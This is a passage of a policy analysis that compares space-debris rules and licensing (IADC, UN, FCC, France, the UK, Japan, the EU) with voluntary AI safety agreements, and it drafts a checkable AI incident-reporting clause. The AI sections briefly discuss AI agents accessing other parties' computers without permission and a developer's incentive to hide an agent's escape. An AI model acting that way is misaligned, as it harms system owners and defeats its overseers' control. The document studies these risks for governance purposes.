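COPUOS also began by gathering facts. Its scientific and technical subcommittee took up debris in 1994 and spent five years on a report about how to measure, model and limit it. After the IADC presented its guidelines to the subcommittee in 2003, the member states set up a working group to write a shorter text rather than simply endorsing the guidelines. The understanding was that the new text would be no stricter technically than the IADC's and would not be legally binding. According to *Space Debris Mitigation Standards*, a summary sheet from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), the subcommittee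 adopted the text in 2007, and the full committee endorsed it later that year before sending it to the General Assembly.

The National Academies offer this sequence as a possible model for rules to stop spacecraft from contaminating other planets. The process was slow. The IADC issued its guidelines nine years after it was founded, and the UN adopted its own version five years later.

### What the UN version left out

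The IADC limits spent craft to 25 years in low Earth orbit, but the UN guidelines only recommend avoiding a "long-term presence" there and don't define "long-term". A government can therefore claim in good faith to follow the UN guidelines while its companies leave spent satellites there for sixty years.

The UN guidelines also omit the IADC's formula for how far a retired geostationary satellite must climb. They ask only that the satellite not interfere with the geostationary region or return to it. The IADC also asks each project to write a debris mitigation plan, including a table that compares the project with each recommendation. None of the seven UN guidelines requires such a plan, which is often the only evidence that an operator took a precaution that can't be seen from the ground.

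The UN text refers readers to the latest version of the IADC guidelines for details. The agencies can therefore revise a number among themselves without reopening a text that needs the consent of every COPUOS member. The weakness of this arrangement is that governments agreed only to the general version.

The wording was general partly because many members of COPUOS had no seat in the IADC and had launched little or nothing. Delegations from developing countries argued that debris rules should not place undue costs on new space programmes, and that the states that had created most of the debris should do most to deal with it. They had reason to worry about a barrier to entry, because a country's first satellite is often small and cheap, with no engine. Such a satellite can meet a 25-year limit only in an orbit low enough for drag to bring it down in time, typically not much above 600 km.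 To use a higher orbit, the builders must add an engine and fuel and learn to operate them, a requirement the established powers had not faced when they started.

The fuel for a small satellite costs only a few thousand dollars in the NASA estimates described earlier, but those estimates leave out the engine. The objection was therefore stronger for engineless satellites in high orbits than for the typical large satellite, which needs an engine anyway. The UN text addressed the objection by allowing exceptions and asking for compliance only as far as feasible. According to UNOOSA's summary, the text also applies mainly to newly designed craft, and to existing ones only "if possible". These allowances helped newcomers, but they also spared established operators from changing satellites already in orbit.

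The committee could have kept the 25-year figure and either given new space states more time to meet it or asked richer agencies to help with the engineering. Both options would have preserved a rule that outsiders could check. But to give some members a longer deadline, the committee would have had to decide which states counted as new, and under consensus any member could have blocked that decision.

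### The seven guidelines and what outsiders can see

The guidelines ask designers to avoid releasing debris during normal operations. In the early decades of spaceflight, satellites routinely shed lens covers, clamps and bolts. A designer can now attach a cover to a hinge or catch the fragments of a separation bolt. When a piece is large enough to track, analysts can usually identify the launch it came from. They can't track smaller pieces, so outsiders can verify this rule only in part.

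**Break-ups during the mission.** Engineers should design a craft to avoid failures that could make it break up. If such a fault develops in orbit, the operator should dispose of the craft and make it safe before it breaks up. Tracking networks soon detect the fragments from a break-up, but the work to prevent one consists of calculations and design choices inside a company. Most satellites never explode, whether or not they were carefully designed, so an intact satellite is weak evidence that its builder did this work.

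Under the guideline on accidental collisions, an operator must estimate and limit the chance of hitting a known object, both at launch and in orbit. If tracking data show a possible collision, the operator should consider delaying the launch or moving the satellite. Outsiders can see when two objects approach each other and whether either one moves. But the guideline sets no probability at which an operator must act, so an operator that considers a manoeuvre and decides against it has still complied. The International Space Station, by contrast, has a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

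**Deliberate destruction.** States and companies should not destroy objects in orbit when that would create long-lived debris. If they judge a break-up necessary, they should carry it out low enough for the fragments to fall soon. This guideline is the easiest of the seven to verify, because every country with a good radar can see the fragments. China destroyed Fengyun-1C in January 2007, weeks before the subcommittee adopted the guideline, and other countries knew about it within days. The guideline's weak point is that the state carrying out the test decides whether it is necessary.

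At the end of a mission, the operator must remove the spacecraft's stored energy by emptying the tanks and batteries, releasing the gas from pressurised containers and, in some cases, stopping spinning wheels. Outsiders can seldom confirm any of this. Disconnecting a battery, for example, changes nothing a telescope could detect. An explosion years later shows that something went wrong, but the operator's own records are usually the only evidence that these steps were completed properly.

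An operator with a spent craft in low Earth orbit should bring it down under control if it can, and otherwise leave it in an orbit that avoids a long stay in the region. It must also consider the risk to people on the ground from parts that survive re-entry. Outsiders can measure the orbit very well, so with the IADC's 25-year limit they can estimate on the day a satellite is abandoned whether it will come down in time. The estimate is uncertain near the limit because the Sun's activity makes the upper air swell and shrink. Without a figure, outsiders can calculate the lifetime equally well but cannot say whether it breaks the rule.

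**Disposal from geostationary orbit.** The operator should move the satellite far enough out that it will not drift back into the protected zone. Telescopes can track the satellite to its new orbit and show whether it stays there. Judging whether it moved far enough again requires numbers, which the IADC supplies in this case.

### The geostationary formula

The IADC asks operators to raise the lowest point of the satellite's orbit above geostationary altitude by at least

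235 km + 1000 × Cr × A/m

The 235 km is the sum of 200 km, the height of the protected zone above the geostationary ring, and 35 km, the furthest that the gravity of the Sun and Moon and the uneven shape of the Earth can pull a retired satellite down. The other term allows for sunlight, which pushes on the satellite and stretches its orbit into an ellipse, bringing its lowest point closer to the Earth. This affects a light satellite with large solar panels more than a heavy, compact one. A is the area facing the Sun in square metres, m is the mass in kilograms once the fuel has gone, and Cr describes how strongly the surface responds to light. Cr is usually between 1.2 and 1.5, and is higher for reflective surfaces.

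For a satellite with Cr = 1.2 and A/m = 0.02 m²/kg, the sunlight term is 1000 × 1.2 × 0.02 = 24 km, so the satellite must rise 235 + 24 = 259 km. A lighter and more reflective satellite, with Cr = 1.5 and A/m = 0.05 m²/kg, has a sunlight term of 75 km and must rise 310 km. The current IADC text also requires a nearly circular orbit, with an eccentricity of at most 0.003.

Raising a geostationary satellite 259 km to dispose of it takes a change in speed of only about 9 metres per second. Holding the satellite in position uses enough fuel each year for a change of roughly 50 metres per second, so disposal shortens its service by about ten weeks. The operator has to set that fuel aside in advance. Fuel gauges are unreliable when a tank is nearly empty, so an operator that waits too long may be unable to finish the climb.

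The formula is a good example of a checkable rule because the operator and an outsider can calculate the same number. The outsider measures the new orbit with a telescope and checks whether the satellite has climbed the required 259 km. The operator knows its satellite's area and mass best and could understate A/m to shrink the sunlight term, but it would gain little. Analysts can estimate the term from how sunlight shifts the orbit over time, and a satellite that climbs less than 235 km fails whatever its area and mass.

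### Four agreements on AI

The four AI agreements differ in who supports them as well as in what they promise.

| Agreement | Supporters | Notable absentees | Main promises | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | Other large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Baidu | Publish a safety framework, define intolerable risks and hold back models that exceed them | Frameworks due by a summit in February 2025 |
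| White House Joint Commitment, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Microsoft, Amazon and all developers outside the US | Internal controls, independent audits and a review committee at board level | None at first; now 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Ten companies and, on the best evidence, six states | The US, China, Google and Meta | Common evaluation methods, independent evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and incident alerts | None |
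| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others | Uncertain; Meta and xAI are not among the companies named | Ten values, including human accountability and safety by design | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that took part in all four agreements. Google and Meta made promises in Seoul and at the White House but not in Paris, so their absence there does not mean they reject voluntary agreements in general.

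The companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and the UK. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks from its most advanced models, and to set thresholds above which it would consider those risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Anyone could check whether a company had published a document by the deadline, but each company chose its own thresholds. A comparable debris rule would let every operator decide how many years count as long-term, provided that it published the number.

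The White House agreement followed a meeting between President Trump and company chiefs. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* connects the latest push for safety with the hacking of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack. The six companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. An independent committee of each company's board would review reports on these controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

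Two months later, the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on more precise terms, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and review committees are due a month later. Semafor, the news outlet LaCasse relies on, described the deadlines as binding, but nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed one.

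The deadlines are a clear improvement, though they apply to setup rather than results. A company can meet the first one by appointing a team and signing a contract with an evaluator. Outsiders can confirm that the team and the contract exist, but not that the team can stop a dangerous test or that the evaluator will see the models that matter. The passivation guideline has the same weakness, since only the operator can see the important work.

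The Dumfries House Principles are the least specific of the four. They are named after the Scottish estate where King Charles met AI leaders in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, humans should stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Other principles cover caution with frontier AI, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work and access to education.

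It is not even clear who signed the principles. LaCasse follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to people who contributed to the text. It presents the principles as values and limits for judging future choices, and states that they do not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. Given that purpose, it would be unfair to fault the text for lacking a deadline, but a company that supports it has also promised nothing that anyone could later show it had failed to do.

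### Who signed in Paris

President Macron of France hosted the Paris meeting, and about fifty people joined by video. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the US did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

Participating governments have published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society bodies, including LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits Sakana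 AI.

The declaration remains open to new endorsements, so the three extra states might have signed late, but that would not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the later list. Stanciuc, writing after the Dutch list came out, still counted six states and ten companies. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reports that Japan's prime minister called for closer cooperation but did not sign. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Andy Burnham's part in the discussion but doesn't mention a signature, which would be an odd omission if he had signed. The shorter list of states is therefore better supported, and the signatures of Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK are doubtful.

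The published wording differs too. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Élysée, the French president's office, calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch version has the same words, but the Canadian one leaves out verification. The difference is probably a drafting accident, and it changes no specific promise. Still, an outsider who wants to hold a signatory to its word needs to know who signed and which text they signed. COPUOS avoided this problem by having its subcommittee, the full committee and the General Assembly work from one official text.

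### Two Paris clauses tested

A checkable rule specifies who must act, what triggers the requirement, the deadline, and how outsiders can find out whether it was met. The IADC's rule for low Earth orbit includes all four. The operator of any spent craft that passes below 2,000 km must act within 25 years, and tracking networks can follow the result. The UN version has no time limit, so tracking data cannot show whether anyone has complied.

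The Paris clause on independent evaluation falls short on three of the four. It identifies the actors reasonably well, as "developers of frontier models", although the declaration doesn't define a frontier model. These developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices.

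No threshold makes an evaluation compulsory, and the developer appears to be the judge of what is appropriate. The wording also sets no deadline, so an evaluation six months after release would satisfy it as well as one before. The evaluators come from outside the company, which is valuable, but nobody is responsible for confirming that they were qualified, that they saw the right model or that an evaluation took place at all. The signatories partly fill this gap in another passage, where they agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they set a date for adding findings to the repository, repeated missing entries could reveal a company that had done nothing.

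The clause on sharing information about incidents is weaker still. Policy makers, researchers and developers commit to information sharing in general, but they do not promise to send any particular report. They only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The information might pass between companies, between governments, or between a company and a government, but the clause doesn't specify who must send it or who should receive it. It covers "serious" incidents involving cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, as well as "material" warning signs, but defines neither adjective. It sets no deadline beyond the word "timely". No outsider is responsible for checking whether companies reported the incidents that occurred.

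There can be good reasons for vague wording. The signatories include companies that make video software, release models for anyone to run, or sell cloud computing, so a single rule might not suit them all. They also lack the technical groundwork that the IADC gave COPUOS. In Paris they promised to establish common standards, tools and methods for evaluation, whereas the space agencies had finished comparable work five years before the UN text. The nearest equivalent of the IADC is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. The declaration gives it a role in making results easier to compare.

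A precise rule is harder to write today for evaluation than for incident sharing. An evaluation rule could require an outside test 30 days before the release of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the EU's AI Act already uses such a threshold for some duties. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, and evaluators do not yet agree on which tests a model must pass. Incident sharing needs less new science, because investigators can often use logs to establish whether an AI agent entered somebody else's computer without permission.

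### An incident clause that passes

A version of the incident clause that answers all four questions might read:

> Each company listed in Annex A will report every case in which an AI model it runs gains access, without the owner's permission, to a computer, account or data belonging to someone outside the company. It will send a first report to the authority named for it in Annex B within 72 hours after its staff or monitoring software first records the event, and a full report within 30 days. It will keep logs of its models' outgoing connections for twelve months and let the authority inspect them. Cloud providers and website hosts listed in Annex C will report any such access they trace to an Annex A company to that company's authority. Every three months the authority will publish, for each company, how many cases the company reported and how many the authority learned of only from others.

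The annexes name who makes each report and who receives it. Whether a report is due depends only on whether a specified event happened, so a company cannot avoid reporting by deciding that an intrusion wasn't serious. The reporting deadline is counted from when a person or a program first records the event, because counting from when managers learned of it would give companies a reason to keep them uninformed. As an outside check, the authority compares two independent sets of reports and can inspect the logs if the reports don't match.

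The reports from cloud providers and website hosts also change a company's incentives. In the earlier example, a developer deciding whether to admit that an agent had escaped faced a 30% chance of discovery, so staying silent had an expected cost of $3 million. If reports from providers doubled that chance, the expected cost would rise to $6 million. A developer that expected to lose $4 million by reporting would then do better to report.

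Existing laws set similar deadlines. EU data protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities, and California's law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Companies covered by these laws already need staff who can recognise an incident and write it up quickly.

The clause would still have faults. It would produce many reports of trivial mistakes, such as an agent opening the wrong customer's test account, and an authority with a small staff might miss the important ones. It covers only models that a company runs itself, since a developer that releases a model for download cannot see what others do with it. Companies might also try to obtain permission in advance through broad terms of service, just as satellite operators can meet a disposal limit by choosing an orbit from which everything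 falls quickly. Choosing such an orbit makes space safer, but a permission hidden in the terms would make nobody safer, so the authority would need to define what counts as the owner's consent.

### What precision would cost in signatures

Nobody has asked the Paris companies to sign such a clause, so the number that would refuse is a guess. Companies that make images or video, such as Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, could probably sign with little difficulty, because their products seldom act on other people's computers. Companies that run many agents, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the most likely to hesitate. If only those two of the ten refused, the clause could miss most of the activity it is meant to cover.

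Signatories' lawyers would object that a prompt and detailed report is also evidence for anyone who sues. OpenAI is already in court over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball notes. Microsoft, which is both a signatory and a large cloud provider, might also have to report its own customers. Governments could reduce the legal risk by keeping the full reports confidential and preventing plaintiffs from using them in court, but that would require legislation in many countries, and the victims of an incident might reasonably object.

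Some governments might also withdraw. Each would have to name an authority with the staff to read technical reports and inspect logs. For a small state, that is harder than signing a declaration, though several small states could share one authority. A precise clause would make it harder to bring in the US. Its president opposes federal legislation on AI, and its agreement with the companies relies on what he called "self-policing".

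Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign the Paris declaration, even though its vague wording would have committed them to very little. COPUOS dropped the numbers from its guidelines, but in return it got the consent of all its members, including the US, Russia and China. The Paris signatories gave up almost as much precision for far less agreement. Vagueness may still have persuaded some of the ten companies to sign, but that gain less clearly justifies the lost precision than COPUOS's did in 2007.

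A company might accept a strict duty more readily if its competitors accepted it at the same time. Treaties often take effect only after a minimum number of states have joined. The incident clause could work the same way, binding no company until, say, four of the six in the White House agreement had accepted it. No company would then have to publish its failures alone. Companies would worry less about looking worse than a rival that reports nothing, though they would still fear lawsuits.

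The space agencies and COPUOS achieved both wide support and precision by using two documents. Many states that would not have accepted a fixed limit on years in orbit consented to the UN guidelines, which refer readers to the IADC text for the numbers that a smaller group of agencies worked out. AI companies could do the same by leaving the Paris declaration open to everyone and putting the incident clause in a separate annex for those willing to accept it. That smaller group could then change 72 hours to 48, or add a new kind of incident, without asking every signatory of the declaration to agree. Similarly, regulators later shortened the 25-year orbital limit without waiting for COPUOS to adopt one.

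## Putting the rules into national space licences

Satellite companies have obligations to their own governments, although they have no seat at COPUOS and no obligations to the UN under the debris guidelines. These obligations arise from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which is forty years older than the guidelines. Article VI makes each member state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for private activities. This was a large exception to the ordinary rules of international law, under which a state is seldom responsible for what a private firm does on its own account.

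Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty lets each state set its own conditions for authorising space activities and does not mention debris. The debris guidelines supply technical content for those conditions, and they become binding on a company when a government writes them into the company's licence. The government has a financial reason to be strict, since it may have to compensate another country for damage the company causes.

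Many states did little about Article VI for decades because they had no private space companies to authorise. *Normative References to Non-Legally Binding Instruments in National Space Laws* (Soucek and Tapio, 2018) describes how the growth of commercial spaceflight changed this. Governments began to pass space laws both to control companies and to attract them, and those aims can conflict.

### One satellite in the American system

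Suppose an American company wants to fly a communications satellite at 650 km. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses the launch. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which mainly regulates the radio spectrum, licenses the satellite's transmitter. A satellite that can't transmit is useless, so the radio licence has become the main American control on the debris that commercial satellites leave in orbit.

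In July 2026 the FCC voted to replace its satellite rules, known as part 25, with a new part 100. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) explains that a company applying for a licence will give the satellite's orbit and expected lifetime on a standard form and certify that it meets a list of fixed criteria. For example, the chance of hitting a large object must be below 1 in 1,000, and the chance that falling wreckage injures someone must be below 1 in 10,000. The company also certifies that the satellite will leave orbit within five years of the end of its mission. Drag alone would probably take longer than that to bring down a satellite at 650 km, so the satellite needs an engine and enough fuel to lower its orbit.

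The company files a debris mitigation plan with the form to support these certifications. If it cannot certify that it will follow a rule, it must ask for a waiver and justify the request.

The FCC has 30 days to decide whether the application is complete, and then normally gives the public 15 days to comment. Competitors and other agencies can point out errors in the debris plan. Staff then presume that an application that meets all the criteria is in the public interest, an approach the FCC calls "default to yes". They do not have to review or approve the debris plan before granting the licence. The plan is mainly there so that the FCC can later compare what the company did with what it promised. Applicants sign under penalty of perjury, and even an inadvertent misstatement can break the rules.

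Once the satellite is in orbit, the company must operate it as the plan describes and report any significant change to the plan within 30 days. It must share forecasts of the satellite's position with a tracking service and respond to collision warnings. Twice a year it must report on close approaches, failed satellites and re-entries. If it fails to dispose of the satellite, the FCC can investigate, negotiate a settlement or impose a fine. In a serious case, the company could lose its licence.

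Several companies objected to relying so heavily on certifications. Verizon warned that more errors might go unchecked, and the satellite operator Viasat wanted detailed evidence wherever a proposal could harm other operators. The FCC replied that applicants must still submit most of the technical information and that the threat of enforcement would keep them honest. That answer is reasonable for facts that outsiders can check, such as a satellite's altitude. It is weaker for engine reliability or the size of a fuel reserve, because engineers settle those before launch and a later penalty cannot change them.

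### The 5-year rule and its new wording

The FCC adopted the 5-year limit in September 2022. It had used the 25-year benchmark until then, but now considered leaving satellites to come down over decades "no longer sustainable". The rule applies to satellites that end their missions in low Earth orbit, or pass through it, and will make an uncontrolled re-entry. Operators must complete disposal "as soon as practicable" and within five years at most (Federal Register, 2024). The FCC allowed a two-year transition, so the limit covers satellites launched after 29 September 2024.

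In October 2025 the FCC proposed the part 100 rules, which kept the five-year limit for leaving orbit. The proposal would have required applicants to certify that their satellites would leave orbit in time. Amazon and Telesat, a Canadian operator, objected that no company can guarantee a future event that is partly outside its control. The final version therefore asks applicants to certify only that their satellites will be "designed and operated to" meet the limit.

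A separate rule on operations still requires disposal within five years, but the FCC added an exception for "catastrophic failure of satellite components", so the operator no longer bears the whole risk of a breakdown. If a company launches 1,000 satellites and 3% of them fail completely before they can be lowered, it may have complied fully and still have left 30 dead satellites in orbit. They would stay there temporarily at 500 km, but practically permanently at 1,000 km.

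The exception is fair to a company that was merely unlucky. But a failure rate depends partly on how carefully the company builds and tests its satellites, so it would be safer if the FCC also required an operator to stop launching once its fleet's failure rate passed a set limit.

Other changes made the duties firmer. Part 25 only required applicants to state that they had assessed and limited the risk of accidental explosions, whereas part 100 directly requires them to limit that risk. Satellites outside geostationary orbit must also be trackable, and their operators must take all possible steps to reduce the risk of a collision after receiving a warning.

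The FCC turned down some of NASA's suggestions. NASA wanted the twice-yearly reports to cover passivation and other end-of-life work, but the FCC decided not to add to operators' paperwork for the time being, so passivation will stay poorly documented. NASA also suggested that operators of large constellations use propulsion to lower their satellites and keep them able to avoid other objects until they reached an altitude of about 250 km. The FCC replied that neither agency had defined a large constellation, and asked for more comments on debris rules.

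### The penalty against Dish

The FCC issued its first fine over space debris in October 2023, to Dish, an American television provider. The fine concerned EchoStar-7, a satellite that Dish had operated in geostationary orbit since 2002. In a plan that the FCC approved in 2012, Dish promised to retire the satellite about 300 km above its working orbit. In February 2022, three months before the planned retirement, Dish found that the satellite had very little fuel left. It reached only about 122 km above that orbit, well inside the protected zone.

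Dish admitted liability, agreed to a compliance programme and paid $150,000. It also pointed out that EchoStar-7 was exempt from the FCC's general rule on minimum disposal altitude, because the satellite was launched 25 days before the rule's cut-off date of 18 March 2002. Dish was liable because it had failed to carry out its own plan. The case shows that a promise in a licence file can bind a company even when the general rule does not apply.

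Dish had revenue of about $16.7 billion in 2022, so it took in the equivalent of the $150,000 fine in less than five minutes. It is more useful to compare the fine with the value of the missing fuel. Climbing the remaining 178 km would have required a change in speed of about 6 metres per second, roughly what a geostationary satellite uses to hold its position for six weeks. If a satellite brought in $50 million a year (an invented figure), six more weeks of service would bring in about $6 million, or forty times the fine.

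Dish seems to have misjudged its fuel rather than gambled on a small penalty, but another operator could decide in advance that the penalty was worth risking. The main deterrent is probably an operator's need for future licences. Dish depended on the FCC for its other satellites and its mobile network's spectrum, so it had reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. This deterrent is much weaker for a company flying its last satellite.

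A deposit would deal with that problem. In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on performance bonds that operators would forfeit if they failed to dispose of their satellites. The bond it adopted in 2026 has a different purpose, which is to stop companies from reserving spectrum they never use. Operators that want priority in sharing certain frequencies must post

B = $10 million − $10 million × D / (0.9 × A)

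where A is the number of satellites the licence authorises and D is the number deployed. For a network of 1,000 satellites, the bond is $10 million at the start, $5 million after 450 launches and nothing after 900. The operator gets its money back just as the fleet it will have to dispose of approaches full size. A disposal bond would work the other way, growing with each launch and shrinking with each successful re-entry.

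Part 100 also sets a standard licence term of 20 years, up from 15 for most satellites. The think tank TechFreedom feared that this would leave more old and unresponsive satellites in geostationary orbit. The FCC answered that it already routinely granted extensions to 20 years, and that operators retire satellites for engineering reasons, not because a licence expires. EchoStar-7 was 20 years old when its fuel ran short, which suggests that a fuel check late in a satellite's life would be worth requiring whatever the licence term.

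### France, the United Kingdom and Japan

Other countries attach the same guidelines to their licences in different ways. UNOOSA's *Compendium Space Debris Mitigation Standards Adopted by States and International Organizations* (2025) has entries from 46 states. Governments write their own entries, and UNOOSA takes no responsibility for the content. Some entries only record that there is no law. Algeria, for example, has launched six satellites and has no national rules on debris, although it would like to see binding ones. China and New Zealand, which both host launches, have no entry. The compendium's contents list shows no updates to the French and British entries, though both countries have since changed how they regulate space. The compendium is useful for finding out what governments are willing to report, but it is not a reliable way to count how many enforce debris rules.

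France puts much of the technical detail into binding rules. Its Space Operations Act of 2008 requires companies to get authorisation from the minister responsible for space, after engineers at the French space agency, CNES, have checked the technical file. A ministerial order of 2011 turned the guidelines into numerical requirements, including a 25-year limit in low Earth orbit and a maximum chance of accidental break-up of 1 in 1,000. A revision in 2024 added requirements for constellations. Companies that operate without authorisation or breach its conditions can be fined €200,000. Under the act, the state also covers damage that authorised operators cause to third parties above a set amount, which can give operators a reason to seek French authorisation even if another country would require less of them.

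The British approach leaves more to the regulator. The Outer Space Act 1986 allows licences to set conditions on preventing the contamination of space and on disposing of a satellite when its work ends, but the act gives no figures. The Civil Aviation Authority, which took over licensing in 2021, judges each application against international guidelines and technical standards. The 1986 act applies to British companies even when they operate abroad, while a 2018 act covers activities carried out from the UK.

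Japan's Space Activities Act, which took full effect in 2018, lists acceptable ways to end a mission, such as bringing the satellite down or moving it to an orbit where it won't get in the way. Official guidance gives the 25-year limit for bringing a satellite down after its mission. Operating a satellite without a licence carries up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 3 million yen, roughly $20,000. But the law covers only satellites controlled using equipment in Japan, so a Japanese company could avoid it by controlling its satellite from abroad.

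The disposal limit is in a federal regulation in the US, a ministerial order in France and official guidance in Japan. Officials can change guidance more quickly than regulations, but a company can more easily challenge it on the grounds that it is not law.

### The EU Space Act

In June 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act, which would replace these differing national rules with common ones on safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact from 2030. It was still not law by early December 2026, but the Parliament's industry committee had adopted its position by 72 votes to one and backed talks with the member states (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, 2026).

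The governments had more doubts, and the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a progress report from May, lists disputes over the act's scope, its treatment of satellites with both civil and military uses, and the rules for foreign operators. Governments also worried about adding an EU procedure to their national ones and asked how the act would affect their liability under the space treaties, since a state would remain responsible for a satellite even if the EU set its safety rules.

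Under the Council's draft, national authorities would still authorise missions, and a separate EU certificate would confirm that an operator met the common rules. A member state could apply stricter rules only where it had an objective need for them. This would help companies that work in several EU countries, but it might prevent one government from tightening its rules before the others, as the FCC did when it adopted the 5-year limit on its own.

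### Which text does the licence refer to?

Many national laws require operators to follow "internationally recognised" debris guidelines without saying which ones. Soucek, a lawyer at ESA, and Tapio, a Finnish space lawyer, criticise this technique, which they call "unspecific normative referencing". A law can safely borrow an outside text only if it identifies the text and the text is precise. For debris, the law often doesn't identify the text, and the text is often imprecise.

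Soucek and Tapio compare three documents that all count as internationally recognised: the IADC guidelines, the UN guidelines and standard 24113 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under the UN guidelines, designers should avoid faults that could cause an accidental break-up during a mission, while under the IADC guidelines they should minimise the potential for one. The ISO standard, in the edition they examined, sets a maximum probability of 1 in 1,000. An operator that calculates a probability of 1 in 500 and launches anyway fails the ISO test, but can argue that it met the other two. If the law mentions only recognised guidelines, it is uncertain whether the operator broke it.

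If the legislature hasn't named a text, the licensing authority can name one in the individual licence. If the authority doesn't, the operator will pick the text that suits it. After an accident the choice may fall to a judge, which Soucek and Tapio consider the worst outcome for everyone involved. Liability for damage in orbit depends on fault, so when a state has paid compensation and tries to recover it from the company, the outcome could depend on which of the three documents the judge thinks the law meant. The judge would also have to decide whether the version in force at launch or at the time of the accident applied.

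A law's wording can add to the uncertainty. Under Finland's space act, an operator "shall seek to ensure" certain results, and Soucek and Tapio doubt that anyone can enforce a duty merely to try. Even the International Law Association's model law, written to help governments draft their own, refers to "international space debris mitigation standards" and gives examples without making clear whether the list is complete.

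Yet Soucek and Tapio want governments to keep such references, for practical reasons. A country that has licensed two or three small satellites seldom has the engineers to write its own debris standard, so it makes sense to copy work that experts have already done. A loose reference also lets the licensing authority adapt its demands to a university's first satellite or a large commercial fleet. If many countries refer to the same few texts, their rules stay similar, and the shared practice might eventually become binding customary law.

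A law can preserve these benefits and still make clear which guideline applies. Australia's rules require a launch applicant to base its debris strategy on a recognised guideline and to identify which one. This lets applicants choose, but ensures that the choice is known before launch. An applicant can still choose the UN text, which has no time limit, so the authority has to set one. Under the Council's draft of the EU act, the EU would instead make the choice for all member states by issuing technical specifications that build on the UN guidelines and the ISO standards.

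The FCC avoids the problem by writing the five-year limit into its own regulations. A statement issued with the 2026 order praises the new rules because they ["establish bright lines and eliminate fuzzy standards"]. This approach works for an agency that can draw on NASA's advice. A small state could get most of the same clarity with almost no work by referring to a dated edition of the IADC guidelines or the ISO standard, provided it keeps the reference up to date.

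### Missions that civil licences do not reach

The FCC licenses only non-government satellites. American agencies, including the armed forces, follow a separate set of government standard practices. Officials last revised these in 2019 and kept the 25-year limit. An agency that departs from them must go through internal review, but no outside regulator oversees it. The exemption is justified by secrecy, but a dead spy satellite is as dangerous as a dead television satellite, and secrecy does not obviously require leaving it in orbit longer.

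The EU is having the same argument about satellites that serve both civil and military customers. According to Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on Space Act*, Andrius Kubilius, the commissioner responsible for space, wants them to have the same technical duties as civil satellites because they pose the same debris risk and an exemption would encourage companies to evade the rules. The Commission's proposal already left out satellites used only for defence. A wider exemption could cover a commercial operator that sold some of its capacity to an army.

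Companies can also look for a lenient state. In December 2017 the FCC refused permission for four satellites built by Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, because they were so small that tracking networks might lose them. Swarm launched them from India a few weeks later anyway. It settled with the FCC for $900,000, six times what Dish later paid. The difference makes some sense, since Swarm had defied a direct refusal, while Dish's satellite had run out of fuel. The two cases suggest that regulators punish flying without a licence more readily than breaking a promise made in one.

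Swarm remained within the FCC's reach because it was an American company that wanted American customers. A firm that set up in a permissive country from the start would be harder to control, but the countries where it wants to sell its services can still impose conditions. The FCC, for example, requires foreign satellite operators to get its approval before serving the US market. But as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Doubles Down on Case by Case Approach to Orbital Debris Mitigation*, a foreign operator can satisfy the debris disclosure requirements by showing that its home country exercises "direct and effective regulatory oversight". The value of the FCC's check therefore depends on how sceptically it reads that evidence.

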